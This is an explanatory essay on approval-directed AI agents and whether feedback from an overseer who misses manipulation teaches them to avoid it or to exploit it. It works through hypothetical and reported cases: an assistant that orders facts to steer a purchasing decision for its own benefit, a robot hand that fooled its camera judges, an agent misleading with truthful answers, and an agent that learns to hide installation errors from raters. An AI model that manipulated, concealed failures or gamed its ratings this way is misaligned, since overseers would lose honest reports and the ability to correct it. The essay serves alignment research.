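# Whether an AI agent can learn to avoid manipulation that its overseer fails to notice

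## Approval-directed agents and the problem of unnoticed manipulation

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses what to do by estimating how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate each possible action. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), developed the proposal in the 2010s as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. Part of its appeal is that an agent that does only what its overseer would approve of seems unlikely to manipulate her, since people object to being manipulated. But much manipulation works only because its target doesn't notice it. An overseer who doesn't notice it will give high ratings to conduct she would otherwise condemn, and it is unclear what an agent would learn from those ratings.

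### The overseer and the agent

Christiano gives the decision rule in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on a website for explanatory writing about alignment, by way of a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Writing $R(a)$ for the overseer's rating of action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the agent's expectation, the rule is

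$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(a)].$$

A goal-directed agent, by contrast, takes whatever action leads to the outcome it ranks highest, whether or not anybody understands why the action works. In chess, it makes the moves that win, while an approval-directed agent makes the moves that Hugh would think good, which is a handicap if Hugh plays badly. Christiano accepts this handicap, under which an action has to look good to both Hugh and the agent, so the weaker of the two limits how well the agent performs.

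The limit is looser than it sounds because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. The rule refers to the rating he would give, and the hypothetical Hugh can have hours to think, powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. "Overseer" therefore covers both a person working alone and a person who judges with the help of AI systems.

Approval-directed agents are one kind of act-based agent, Christiano's term in Arbital's *Act based agents* for systems that serve their users' short-term preferences, meaning preferences about what the system does now. He lists three kinds: the approval-directed agent, which takes the action the user would most approve of; the imitation learner, which takes the action she would tell it to take; and the narrow value learner, which takes the action she would prefer it to take. The boundary of the class is not sharp. A chess player may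 have preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning, the reputation that winning brings and living a fulfilling life, and Christiano says he does not know exactly where along that range the important difference falls.

According to Arbital, an approval-directed agent treats a user's instruction as evidence about which individual steps she would approve of. If she tells it to paint all the cars pink, she would weigh both getting the cars painted and the side effects, and she would reject a plan whose side effects were huge.

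A person's short-term preferences include some about the agent itself. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano thinks most people want to stay informed about what the system is doing, keep effective control of their resources, and be able to find and correct mistakes in the system. An agent disposed to keep its overseer in that position is corrigible. An agent that manipulates her is not, because it steers her decisions even though she remains formally in charge.

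### How feedback becomes a learned standard

No real overseer could rate everything an agent considers doing. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, and that supervising a useful AI system would probably take billions or trillions of evaluations, far more than anyone could hire people to make. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's scheme for building such agents; Byrnes doubts that it would work well but thinks the idea of approval-direction is worth saving.) The agent therefore needs a learned standard to stand in for the overseer, which is a model fitted to the judgments she has given and applied to actions she has never seen. Byrnes asks what happens when the learned standard and the overseer disagree.

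*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a working system that uses this mechanism. The system trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Three processes run side by side. In the first, the agent acts, and the algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that a second neural network, the reward predictor, assigns to its behaviour. In the second, the system selects pairs of video clips of that behaviour, one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who marks which clip she prefers, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The third process fits the reward predictor to all the comparisons so far.

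The fitting rests on an assumption about how preferences arise. If $\hat{R}(\sigma)$ is the total reward that the predictor assigns to clip $\sigma$, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^2)}}.$$

A lead of one unit of reward means she should prefer the first clip about 73% of the time, and a lead of three units about 95%. The system adjusts the predictor until these probabilities match her recorded answers as closely as possible. The predictor then evaluates most of the agent's behavior. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*. *When Your AIs Deceive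 You* notes that developers have since used variants of the method in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that the overseer answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability that the overseer prefers one clip to another at 95%, however large the gap in reward. This is a reasonable model of an overseer who makes occasional mistakes, but not of one who misreads the same sort of clip in the same way every time. The system also trains several predictors on different samples of the comparisons and asks the overseer about the pairs on which they disagree most, so it is less likely to ask about pairs on which they all agree, whether or not they are right.

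Strictly speaking, the 2017 system is not approval-directed, because its algorithm maximises the sum of predicted rewards over time and so can favour an action now for the sake of better scores later. An approval-directed agent, as Abram Demski (2018) describes it in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, maximises approval of each individual action and does not plan for the total. Such an agent would still need a learned standard, and one of the two main problems Demski raises for the proposal is how anyone could trust that standard. Christiano sketched an agent on Arbital that learns approval purely from examples, but commented that he would not want to use it in a high-stakes situation.

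### Actual and informed approval

So far, "approval" has meant two things. Actual approval is the rating the overseer gives, even if she has failed to notice something. Informed approval is the rating she would give if she knew what the agent knows about the action and its effect on her. The two ratings agree for many actions, but they differ when the agent knows something she doesn't that would change her rating.

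The standard illustration is a robot hand from the 2017 experiments that was supposed to grasp an object. Its judges watched on a screen from a single viewpoint, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it never acquired the fine motor skills that real grasping needs. The judges' actual approval was high, but their informed approval would have been low, since a view from the side would have shown that the hand wasn't holding the object. OpenAI could fix this because its researchers had found out what the hand was doing. They added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth, which brought actual approval back into line with informed approval. The hand could have learned this behavior without any idea that there were judges to fool.

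One version of the rule on Arbital has the agent predict how Hugh would rate an action if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. What the agent predicts depends on how much "the current situation" includes. If it includes the agent's reasons for acting and the effect the agent expects to have on Hugh, the agent is predicting informed approval. If it includes only what Hugh would ordinarily find out, a few hours of thought may leave him as mistaken as he was at the start. The question in Christiano's *Corrigibility*, "how happy would you be if I did *a*?", also doesn't specify how much the overseer would know. Christiano is aware of this gap, and writes elsewhere of actions that win "reported approval but not real approval".

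Informed approval is the answer to a hypothetical question, so nobody ever observes it, and a poorly chosen hypothetical can make it misleading. Christiano worries that a person who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities, or even convince herself that she was living in a simulation. He prefers to imagine her thinking for a few hours under completely normal conditions. The definition used here is similarly modest, adding facts to what the overseer knows but leaving her otherwise unchanged.

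### The two suppliers

Suppose an overseer runs purchasing for a small manufacturer and asks an AI assistant to compare two parts suppliers, Alder and Birch. Alder is cheaper and is the better choice given her stated priorities. But the assistant will manage the deliveries, and Birch's contract sets looser delivery targets, so with Birch the assistant's monthly reports will show nearly every target met. The assistant writes a comparison that is accurate and omits no relevant fact. It opens with Birch's strengths and gives Alder's lower price late, after the overseer has begun to lean towards Birch. The assistant chose this order because it would lead her to pick Birch. She picks Birch, notices nothing odd, and rates the report highly for its clarity.

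Psychologists have produced much the same effect in the laboratory. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) asked each participant to choose between two restaurants, one of them inferior by that participant's own earlier judgments. Participants first saw the information that favoured the inferior restaurant, which made it the early leader. They then distorted later information to favour whichever restaurant was leading, and a majority chose the inferior one. Those who did were as confident as people who chose the better restaurant, and had no reliable awareness that they had distorted the information. In *Leader-Driven Primacy*, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) found that the order of product attributes could bias a choice between two brands, including when one brand was inferior.

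These were minor consumer choices. In the restaurant study, participants had also adjusted the inferior option themselves until it seemed equal to a restaurant they had rejected, so it may have been only slightly worse. A purchasing manager with a year's contract at stake may well read more carefully. The supplier example depends only on the weaker claim that order can sometimes change a person's choice without their noticing, which the experiments support.

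Small changes to the story give cases of three kinds.

- **Manipulation that the overseer notices.** She sees that the report leaves Alder's price to the last page, asks why, and gives it a low rating. Actual and informed approval are both low.
- **Manipulation that she misses but would object to if told.** This is the story as first given. Her actual approval is high. If someone showed her that the assistant had picked the order to move her towards Birch, and what the assistant stood to gain, she would be annoyed and would mark the report down. "Unnoticed manipulation", without qualification, means a case of this kind.
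- **Influence about which she would be unsure, or mistaken, even if told everything.** Suppose the assistant judges that she cares too much about price. It opens with a vivid and accurate account of a factory that stood idle for want of parts, expecting that this will make reliability matter more to her. It does. Told all of this afterwards, she may be unable to say whether the assistant taught her something or worked on her. She may also say with confidence that she was glad of the lesson, and be wrong, because she is now judging with the priorities that the story gave her.

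How noticeable a manipulation is depends partly on the overseer. A sharp colleague, a second AI system checking the first, or an audit six months later could each expose the ordering of the Birch report. None of them would help as much with the story of the idle factory, because the overseer already has all the facts in that case.

Unnoticed manipulation therefore raises the question of how an agent could learn the verdict its overseer would give if she were informed, when her feedback does not contain it. The idle factory instead raises the question of what manipulation is, since even a complete record of her informed judgments might not contain the right answer.

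### Disposition and training

Discussions of approval-directed agents often confuse the question of what an agent with the right disposition would do with the question of whether training can produce such an agent.

Christiano argues that an overseer would object to manipulation and that a capable agent could predict this. The argument concerns the agent's disposition and assumes that the agent is already trying to act on the overseer's preferences. He makes this assumption explicit in *Corrigibility*, where he writes that if people are on average unhappy with how corrigible such an agent is, then "by construction" it has made a mistake about what they want. He adds that the discussion applies mostly to the training distribution (cases like those the agent learned from), and he sets aside how reliable the learned predictor would be elsewhere.

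The question about training includes generalisation, which is how a trained system behaves in cases unlike those it received feedback on. Christiano grants on Arbital that agents selected for maximising reported approval in test cases may not maximise it in general. He compares them with humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive success but who do not reliably pursue it.

Describing the right disposition and training an agent to have it are separate problems. A reader could be sure that an agent guided by informed approval would put Alder's price where the overseer would see it in time, yet doubt that an overseer who rated the Birch report highly could train such an agent. Another reader might trust developers to instil any disposition they can describe, yet be unable to describe the one that would handle the idle factory correctly. The same division applies to the assistant's motive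 in the example. An agent that chooses each action purely on that action's own rating has no reason to consider how its later work will look, whereas one that seeks the most total approval over time has a reason to prefer Birch. The report's high rating is compatible with either motive.

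## The argument that a helpful agent will not manipulate because its overseer would object

The proponents' case starts from an agent that already acts on its predictions of what its overseer would approve of. Paul Christiano, who put the case most fully in *Corrigibility*, concludes that such an agent will not manipulate her, even if nobody has written a rule against manipulation. His reasoning comes to this:

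1. The agent takes the action that it predicts the overseer would rate highest.
2. If the agent is considering an action because the action would manipulate her, then it knows that the action would manipulate her.
3. She would object to an action that manipulates her.
4. An agent able to work out how to manipulate her is also able to predict that she would object.
5. So the agent predicts a low rating for the manipulative action and takes a different one.

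If the assistant opened its report with Birch's strengths because that order would lead the overseer to favor Birch, it can state that reason in a sentence and predict that she would be annoyed to hear it. This is true even if she would never have spotted the trick herself, because the assistant relies on its prediction of what she would think of the whole plan, including the trick.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to switching the agent off. An act-based agent turns off when the overseer presses the button because that is what she prefers, so its designers don't have to balance its incentives delicately. He contrasts this with a line of thought that goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that almost all AI systems will protect their goals from modification. Omohundro treated systems with preferences about their own goals as a somewhat pathological exception.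 Christiano suspects they will be the typical case, since an overseer has views on whether her agent resists correction and an act-based agent acts on those views.

### Why the objection should be easy to predict

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Christiano's first reason for accepting this step is that an agent needs to know very little about people to predict the objection. On Arbital he writes that "only the vaguest understanding of humans" is enough to guess that a user would not approve of the agent killing her. He thinks a rough model is also enough to predict that she doesn't want the agent to lie to her. The assistant could therefore misjudge how the overseer weighs price against reliability and still be right that she would resent a report arranged to steer her.

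Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that this notion of what is easy is very anthropocentric, since people find it easy to tell when somebody is misleading somebody else, but a machine may not. Christiano replied that looking at a description of a strategically deceptive course of action and answering the question "is agent X being misled?" is objectively easier than devising that course of action. He claimed that this holds for any kind of mind.

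The claim is plausible for the Birch report. To devise the report, the assistant had to predict what the overseer would read first, how favouring one option early would affect her reading of later facts, and how little weight she would then give to a lower price. Once it has predicted that she will pick Birch from this report but would pick Alder if the same facts came in a different order, it has little left to work out.

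This comparison covers only manipulation that the agent devises deliberately. The robot hand found its trick by trial and error, and a system trained by reinforcement learning could learn to write manipulative reports the same way, because such reports happened to score well. It would never consider an action *because* the action was manipulative, so the second step would not apply to it. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest against deliberate manipulation and much weaker against manipulation learned by trial and error.

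Christiano's other reason is that prediction improves with intelligence. A more capable agent is therefore less likely to mispredict its overseer, whereas people usually worry that agents become more dangerous as they become more capable. Developers will also collect a great deal of evidence about how well agents predict their overseers long before the stakes are high. If near-future systems predict well enough to be corrigible, he expects their superintelligent successors to do so too.

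Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme or unforeseen ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano hopes that people will supervise the agent's individual steps of reasoning during training, so that corrigibility shapes how the agent thinks. He doesn't expect the agent to treat corrigibility as a principle to examine. They therefore disagree partly about what sort of system developers will build, and Christiano allows that their views may be closer than they appear once each accounts for the other's assumptions.

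### What happens to small errors

An agent could also refrain from manipulation because it shares the overseer's long-term goals and sees that keeping her in control serves them. Christiano regards this kind of corrigibility as fragile. If the agent's goals differ slightly from hers, keeping her in control no longer serves the agent's goals, and the two become adversaries. He sees the same danger in agents that infer a person's values and pursue them, if the inferred values differ slightly from what she would conclude on reflection. An agent that avoids manipulation simply because its overseer objects to it doesn't need its goals to match hers so closely.

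Christiano thinks that small errors in an agent of this kind would tend to shrink. An agent with only an approximate idea of what its overseer wants could still predict that she would prefer it to understand her better, so it would help her improve its understanding. If it built a successor, it would try to build one that shared her preferences more exactly than it did. He describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", in which an agent that starts close enough moves towards what its overseer wants.

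He concedes that some changes to an agent that look small would take it out of the basin, and that developers would have to design agents for which such changes are unlikely. The argument mostly sets aside cases unlike those in training. For these, he puts most hope in adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them. In a postscript, he grants that an agent that has to learn corrigible reasoning may fail to apply it in new situations, and that learned corrigibility is "not itself an adequate protection" against such failures.

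A slightly wrong idea of manipulation is harder to correct when the overseer doesn't notice the manipulation it leads to. She can correct the agent if she discovers the error, but otherwise the agent has to realise that she would want to know and tell her. An agent that wrongly thinks a certain kind of steering is harmless has no reason to bring it up.

### Asking the overseer now or later

The argument so far refers to the rating that the overseer "would give" but not to when she would give it. The timing greatly affects the agent's incentives, and Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* shows why, starting with a simpler failure.

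Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with whatever supplies it. A machine that predicts its future reward and acts to increase it has an incentive to do this, for example by rewriting the software that computes the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because a change of design removes the incentive. In the changed design, the machine scores each plan with its current scoring rule instead of predicting the score the rule will give later. A plan to rewrite the rule then scores poorly, because it accomplishes nothing by the current rule.

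The hard problem arises when the score depends on a person's opinion, because the machine can influence that opinion. Demski presents approval-directed agents as a second use of the same manoeuvre, this time with the human inside the loop in which the agent chooses its actions. Steven Byrnes spells out the parallel in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. An agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human to raise it, but if the agent scores its plans by the current human's judgement, "brainwash the human" scores badly, because she has not yet been brainwashed and doesn't want to be.

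In symbols, let $R_{\text{now}}(a)$ be the overseer's rating of a proposed action $a$ before it has had any effect on her, and $R_{\text{after}}(a)$ her rating once it has. The two agents choose

$$a_{\text{later}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{after}}(a)], \qquad a_{\text{present}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{now}}(a)].$$

Suppose the purchasing overseer would rate an even-handed report 7 out of 10 whether she was asked before or after reading it. She would rate the Birch report 9 after reading it, but only 2 if someone described the plan to her beforehand, including the reason for the order. The first agent writes the Birch report and the second writes the even-handed one. The second agent doesn't need a specific aversion to manipulation, because its score is set before the report can change her opinion.

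Demski stresses that the agent seeks approval one action at a time. This removes an important motive for manipulation, because an agent that ignores its future ratings gains nothing by influencing how the overseer will rate it next month. But if she rates a report after reading it, the agent still has a motive to write one that manipulates her as she reads. An example from the discussion of Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes people asking a system for a plan to align a superintelligence. If the system's goal is for them to be pleased with its answer in the short term, it will try to please and convince them, and whether the plan is correct will be secondary. If its goal is for them to be pleased in the long term, it will try to take over the world and brainwash them. The shorter horizon makes the manipulation less drastic, but the motive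 disappears only if the answer cannot influence how it is judged.

No overseer can literally give such a judgment because, as Byrnes observes, an AI's plans are expressed in its own inscrutable model of the world, and inspecting even one would be difficult and might be impossible. The agent instead uses a learned standard that stands in for the overseer and has her limitations as well as her objections. Byrnes worries mainly that this would hold the agent back, because a copy of the present overseer can't tell whether an idea in advanced physics is worth pursuing if she has never come across the concepts. The same limitations could weaken the protection against manipulation. If the overseer doesn't know that the order of facts can change her choice, a copy of her may not object to a plan to order them in a particular way, unless the plan includes its purpose.

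### Pride as a human example

Byrnes thinks that people sometimes do what Demski describes, and he gives an everyday example. Alex takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into believing that he is honest, even if he were extremely confident that the trick would work. Hugh would be impressed once the trick had succeeded. But while Alex is deciding, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so the plan seems bad to him.

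In Byrnes's account, Alex evaluates plans by whether an imagined Hugh would approve of them, while the real Hugh is someone Alex could deceive. Byrnes attributes the feeling of pride to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. He hypothesises that this drive gives people a small burst of pleasure when they think something that a person they admire would approve of. Byrnes studies the brain because he expects powerful AI to work on similar principles, and he concludes that what can happen in a human brain may also be possible in such an AI.

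The example shows that someone can be averse to deceiving another person even when certain of getting away with it, but it is much weaker evidence that the aversion would be dependable. Byrnes adds in a footnote that Alex might trick Hugh anyway, if other considerations outweighed his pride. In another footnote, he concedes that what matters is what Alex *believes* Hugh values, and Alex may be wrong. If Alex wrongly believes that Hugh doesn't mind a flattering omission, pride will not stop him from making one. In the discussion of an earlier essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes wrote that he had "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), though he had no proof that it couldn't.

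Byrnes had mentioned that people can take pride in acting in ways that a cartoon character or Jesus would approve of. A commenter on the 2026 essay asked what would keep this imagined approval in line with what is actually good. If it drifts, the commenter wrote, "there is no feedback loop to correct it". The commenter also doubted that many people who work on hard questions are moved mainly by imagined approval, and thought they mostly want the approval of people around them.

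Byrnes answered that he was not proposing a plan for aligning AI and did not have one. He was more interested in what a few people sometimes do than in what people mainly do, because if even a few people do something, a brain can do it, and he could then try to work out how. He thinks some people act on their image of themselves as honest or brave when they are confident that nobody will ever find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. Such motives grow out of a lifetime of other people's approval, but people who act on them are not doing so to win more approval.

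This deals with another commenter's suspicion that pride is only a calculation about reputation, since Hugh would turn against Alex if the truth came out. The objection about drift still stands. The approval Alex receives over the years keeps adjusting his imagined Hugh, but the real Hugh can react only to conduct he hears about. If the imagined Hugh is too lenient about things the real Hugh never discovers, nothing in Byrnes's account would make the imagined Hugh stricter. Byrnes ended the essay by saying he doesn't know whether the human case points to a way of building safe AI.

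### Questioning the agent

In a 2018 exchange, Christiano proposed a way to tell whether an agent is trying to influence its overseer without her knowledge. He was responding to the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, who had argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that a list of forbidden techniques would not be enough. An AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation would not need to threaten, trick or bully people. Christiano replied that the pleasantness of the conversation doesn't matter. If asked whether he wanted his AI to choose its actions to make him value something without his knowing, he would say no.

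In his test, he first asks the agent what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants to get him to believe something, he tells it that it has misunderstood him, that influencing his beliefs in ways he doesn't endorse is bad, and that it should be careful about doing so. A corrigible agent then changes its behaviour. If the agent instead gives a dishonest or unrepresentative answer, he asks related questions and looks for inconsistencies. To keep its first answer looking accurate, the agent has to distort its later answers to match, which takes more planning and becomes more plainly wrong with each round. By the end, the agent is either behaving corrigibly or using an elaborate set of lies, or something equally sophisticated, to stop him from understanding the situation.

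Christiano finds this promising because he sees no borderline cases between the two outcomes, and he thinks the distinction could define corrigibility even for agents that nobody actually questions. He offered the idea tentatively, agreeing in the same comment that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely or had a training method they believed would produce it.

Armstrong thought this a better account of corrigibility than others he had seen, but objected that it relies heavily on the agent succeeding in informing the human, and that "it's trivial to mislead the human with truthful answers". His essay describes a valet who brings the family photograph albums to an ageing billionaire who is writing his will. The billionaire won't get through all of them, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by choosing which pictures to put on top. Armstrong says that an artificial valet asked about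 its goal could reply, without lying, that it wants to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies.

The supplier assistant could do the same. It could truthfully say of the Birch report, "I wanted to give you a clear comparison against your priorities." If the overseer asks why the price comes so late, the assistant can truthfully say that it described one supplier in full before turning to the other. She would learn the real reason if she asked whether it chose the order to make her prefer Birch. But people seldom ask such a question unless they already suspect something, and an overseer who hasn't noticed the manipulation suspects nothing.

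Christiano could reply that an agent that chooses truthful answers to keep its overseer uninformed is already working to undermine her understanding, so his definition groups it with agents that lie. That seems right, so Armstrong's reply weakens the test as a means of detection more than it weakens the distinction behind it. But it raises some doubt about whether the distinction is as sharp as promised, since an agent's deception could fall anywhere between one convenient omission and an elaborate set of lies. Armstrong was fairly hopeful that researchers could get AI systems to give accurate and informative answers, through training on examples or by formal methods. Another participant pointed out that an agent with biased views could answer every question honestly and still persuade its user to make a mistake, which is a problem for the dispute over education rather than for a test of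 hidden aims.

### Harm that happens to go unnoticed

The proponents do not claim that an approval-directed agent would never do anything its overseer would hate. In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai asked another participant how to classify a failure in which a user asks his AI to make him some money and it breaks into his bank undetectably, without knowing that this is against his morals.

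Christiano did not consider the agent in this example incorrigible, because he thought it had made a mistake about what its user wants. He expected a competent agent to avoid this particular mistake but didn't think anyone could rule out such mistakes in general. He also thought that even this mistake would not be nearly bad enough to take the agent out of the basin of attraction. The case would be different if the agent had hacked undetectably *because* it knew the user would correct it if he noticed, or if it had cut back the usual ways of informing people or asking for their corrections.

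One way to separate the cases is to ask what the agent would have done if it had expected him to notice. The mistaken agent would still have broken into the bank, and he would have seen it and objected, whereas the incorrigible agent would have changed its plan. Similarly, if the purchasing assistant put Birch first to steer the overseer, it was relying on her not to notice, and would have chosen differently if it had expected her to ask about the order. An assistant that put Birch first because its template begins with the longest-established supplier might influence her just as strongly, but its choice didn't depend on whether she would notice.

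Christiano thinks the deliberate cases are much easier to avoid because they are "failures of commission". To conceal something from its overseer, an agent has to plan the concealment, and it can use the learned standard to detect that part of the plan. In his example, an agent works backwards from a goal and arrives at the step of making sure that a "meddlesome human" can't stop it. The agent should notice that this step is bad. He also advises asking an AI for the fastest way to make toast together with that method's possible advantages and drawbacks, rather than asking only for the fastest way and checking the answer afterwards. The system should work out the advantages and drawbacks while it devises the method, so that all of its planning takes into account what the user would mind.

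The argument is more defensible if it is limited to the claim that a helpful agent won't look for gaps in its overseer's attention, though it may still manipulate the overseer through some of those gaps by accident. But deliberate and accidental manipulation look identical from the outside, and the overseer notices neither, so the overseer's reaction can't be what teaches the agent to avoid the deliberate kind.

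### What the argument assumes about the learned standard

The overseer isn't present to judge each plan, so a standard takes her place. The third and fourth steps are claims about that standard, and they hold only if it has certain properties.

The standard must cover what the agent is trying to do as well as what it produces. The reward predictor of 2017 scored short stretches of behaviour, which contain no record of purpose. A standard that scored finished reports in the same way could not take into account why the assistant had put Birch first, and the agent's knowledge that its action is manipulative, which is the second step of the argument, would not affect the score.

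The agent's understanding of what the user wants must also keep pace with its ability to plan. A participant in the discussion of Dai's essay suggested that trouble starts when an agent plans with a better model of the user than the one it uses to work out what he wants. The agent might then get his values wrong but foresee that he would interfere if he learned what it was pursuing. Hiding its goal from him would then be the best course according to the mistaken values. Christiano replied that an agent which asks what is best according to its estimate of the user's values will never be robustly corrigible, however good the estimate. He would have the agent ask what it should do *given* that the estimate is its best guess, because it would then have a reason to find out more from the user.

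Above all, the standard must predict informed approval. Write $R_A$ for actual approval, $R_I$ for informed approval and $\hat{R}$ for the learned standard, and let $m$ be the report that steers the overseer without her noticing and $h$ the even-handed one. In a case of unnoticed manipulation

$$R_A(m) > R_A(h) \quad \text{but} \quad R_I(m) < R_I(h).$$

The agent will write the even-handed report only if $\hat{R}(m) < \hat{R}(h)$. This holds if its standard accurately predicts the overseer's informed approval, but the inequality is reversed if the standard accurately predicts her actual approval. When Christiano says that the overseer would object, he must mean that she would object if she knew what the agent was doing, because in these cases she doesn't object. His point that smarter agents predict better applies whichever kind of approval the agent predicts. Intelligence will make an agent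 better at recognising what its overseer would resent if it predicts informed approval, but better at recognising what she will miss if it predicts actual approval. The argument assumes that training has produced an agent that predicts informed approval, although the ratings available for training record only $R_A$.

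## The argument that feedback which misses manipulation teaches the wrong lesson

If an overseer gives low ratings only to manipulation she notices, her ratings fit two rules. Under the *manipulation rule*, she objects to manipulation, and under the *noticing rule*, she objects to manipulation that she notices. The purchasing assistant's learned standard would give the Birch report a low score if it followed the manipulation rule, but a high score if it followed the noticing rule, because it would correctly predict that the overseer would find nothing wrong.

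Both rules fit the overseer's ratings in the cases where she catches the manipulation. Where she misses it, she marks the case as approved, which is what the noticing rule predicts and the opposite of what the manipulation rule predicts. So the objection is that her feedback supports the wrong rule, not just that it leaves the agent to choose between the two. An agent that learns her ratings accurately will learn to treat the manipulation she misses as acceptable.

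### The cost of twenty wrong predictions

In an invented example, an overseer rates 1,000 actions, 100 of which are manipulative. She catches 80 of these and disapproves of them. She approves of everything else, including the 20 manipulations she missed. The noticing rule, that she disapproves of manipulation she notices, predicts all 1,000 ratings correctly, as long as the learner can tell what she will notice. The manipulation rule, that she disapproves of all manipulation, gets the 20 missed cases wrong.

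A rule can be worth keeping despite a few errors if it is simple enough. One standard way to make the trade is to ask how many bits it would take to write down all the ratings with the help of the rule, counting both the description of the rule and the corrections to its mistakes. The better rule is the one with the smaller total. For a rule that is wrong 2% of the time, the most economical code spends about 0.03 bits on each correct prediction and 5.64 bits on each wrong one. The corrections therefore cost

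$$980 \log_2\frac{1}{0.98} + 20 \log_2\frac{1}{0.02} = 1000\,H(0.02) \approx 141 \text{ bits},$$

where $H$ is the binary entropy function. If $L_M$ is the length of the manipulation rule and $L_N$ the length of the noticing rule, the manipulation rule wins only if

$$L_M + 141 < L_N.$$

More feedback of the same kind makes this harder. With 10,000 ratings in the same proportions, the corrections take about 1,414 bits, but neither rule gets longer. If the noticing rule were 1,000 bits longer than the manipulation rule, the manipulation rule plus its corrections would be the shorter description for roughly the first 7,000 ratings, and the noticing rule would be shorter from then on. Neural networks do not literally compare description lengths, so these numbers show which way the ratings push a learner, but we can't use them to predict when a real one would switch.

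If the 20 missed cases were instead left out of the training data, both rules would predict every rating. Which one the agent learned would then depend on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit equally well. Developers can't just delete the missed cases, because nobody knows which they are. They could ask the overseer to rate only actions so simple that she would catch any manipulation in them, but then the agent would get no feedback on subtle manipulation.

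The calculation also assumes that her lapses follow a pattern. If she missed one manipulation in five at random, no rule could predict which ones, and the noticing rule would lose its advantage. But the judges of the robot hand and the participants in the restaurant experiment erred in consistent ways, and a learner can learn such patterns.

An agent in training also helps to decide which actions its overseer rates. If it settled on the manipulation rule early and stopped manipulating, she would have no manipulation to miss, and her later ratings would not push it towards the noticing rule. If it kept experimenting, her disapproval would eliminate the 80 manipulations she catches and leave the 20 she misses, which would all have good ratings.

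Christiano accepts the core of this objection. His essay *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers an AI that learns to answer questions from human-labelled examples. He hopes it will learn the "intended policy" of reporting what it believes, but it might learn the "instrumental policy" of giving whatever answer scores well. When the labels contain predictable errors, the instrumental policy scores better than the intended one. He writes that he has traditionally avoided training AI this way, largely because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy.

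### Raters who see only part of what happens

Leon Lang and colleagues state the objection mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They consider an agent that sees everything relevant and a rater who sees only part of it. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and uses it to compare the agent's performances. Standard training from human feedback treats the rater's choices as if she had seen everything.

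Let $G(s)$ be the true value to her of a course of events $s$, let $o(s)$ be what she sees of it, and let $B(s' \mid o)$ be the probability she gives to $s'$ after seeing $o$. Training then recovers the value that events appear to have,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

Lang and colleagues prove that, if a given course of events always looks the same to the overseer, unlimited comparisons lead to an agent that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$. Maximising $G_{\text{obs}}$ is a version of the noticing rule, and infinite data only makes the agent follow that rule more exactly.

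In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics card driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the card. The rater sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure, and she assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to the hidden failure.

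The agent learns to hide errors if $p_{\text{hide}}$ is small enough. To see how small, write $v_{\text{skip}}$ for the value of skipping the installation, $v_{\text{shown}}$ for a failure that appears in the log and $v_{\text{hidden}}$ for a failure that doesn't. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so only failures make a difference. Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when

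$$p_{\text{hide}}\, v_{\text{hidden}} + (1 - p_{\text{hide}})\, v_{\text{skip}} > v_{\text{shown}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{v_{\text{skip}} - v_{\text{shown}}}{v_{\text{skip}} - v_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

If skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden one −6, the agent gets a better rating by hiding a failure unless the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals one. So even a fairly suspicious rater would reward hiding. In simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

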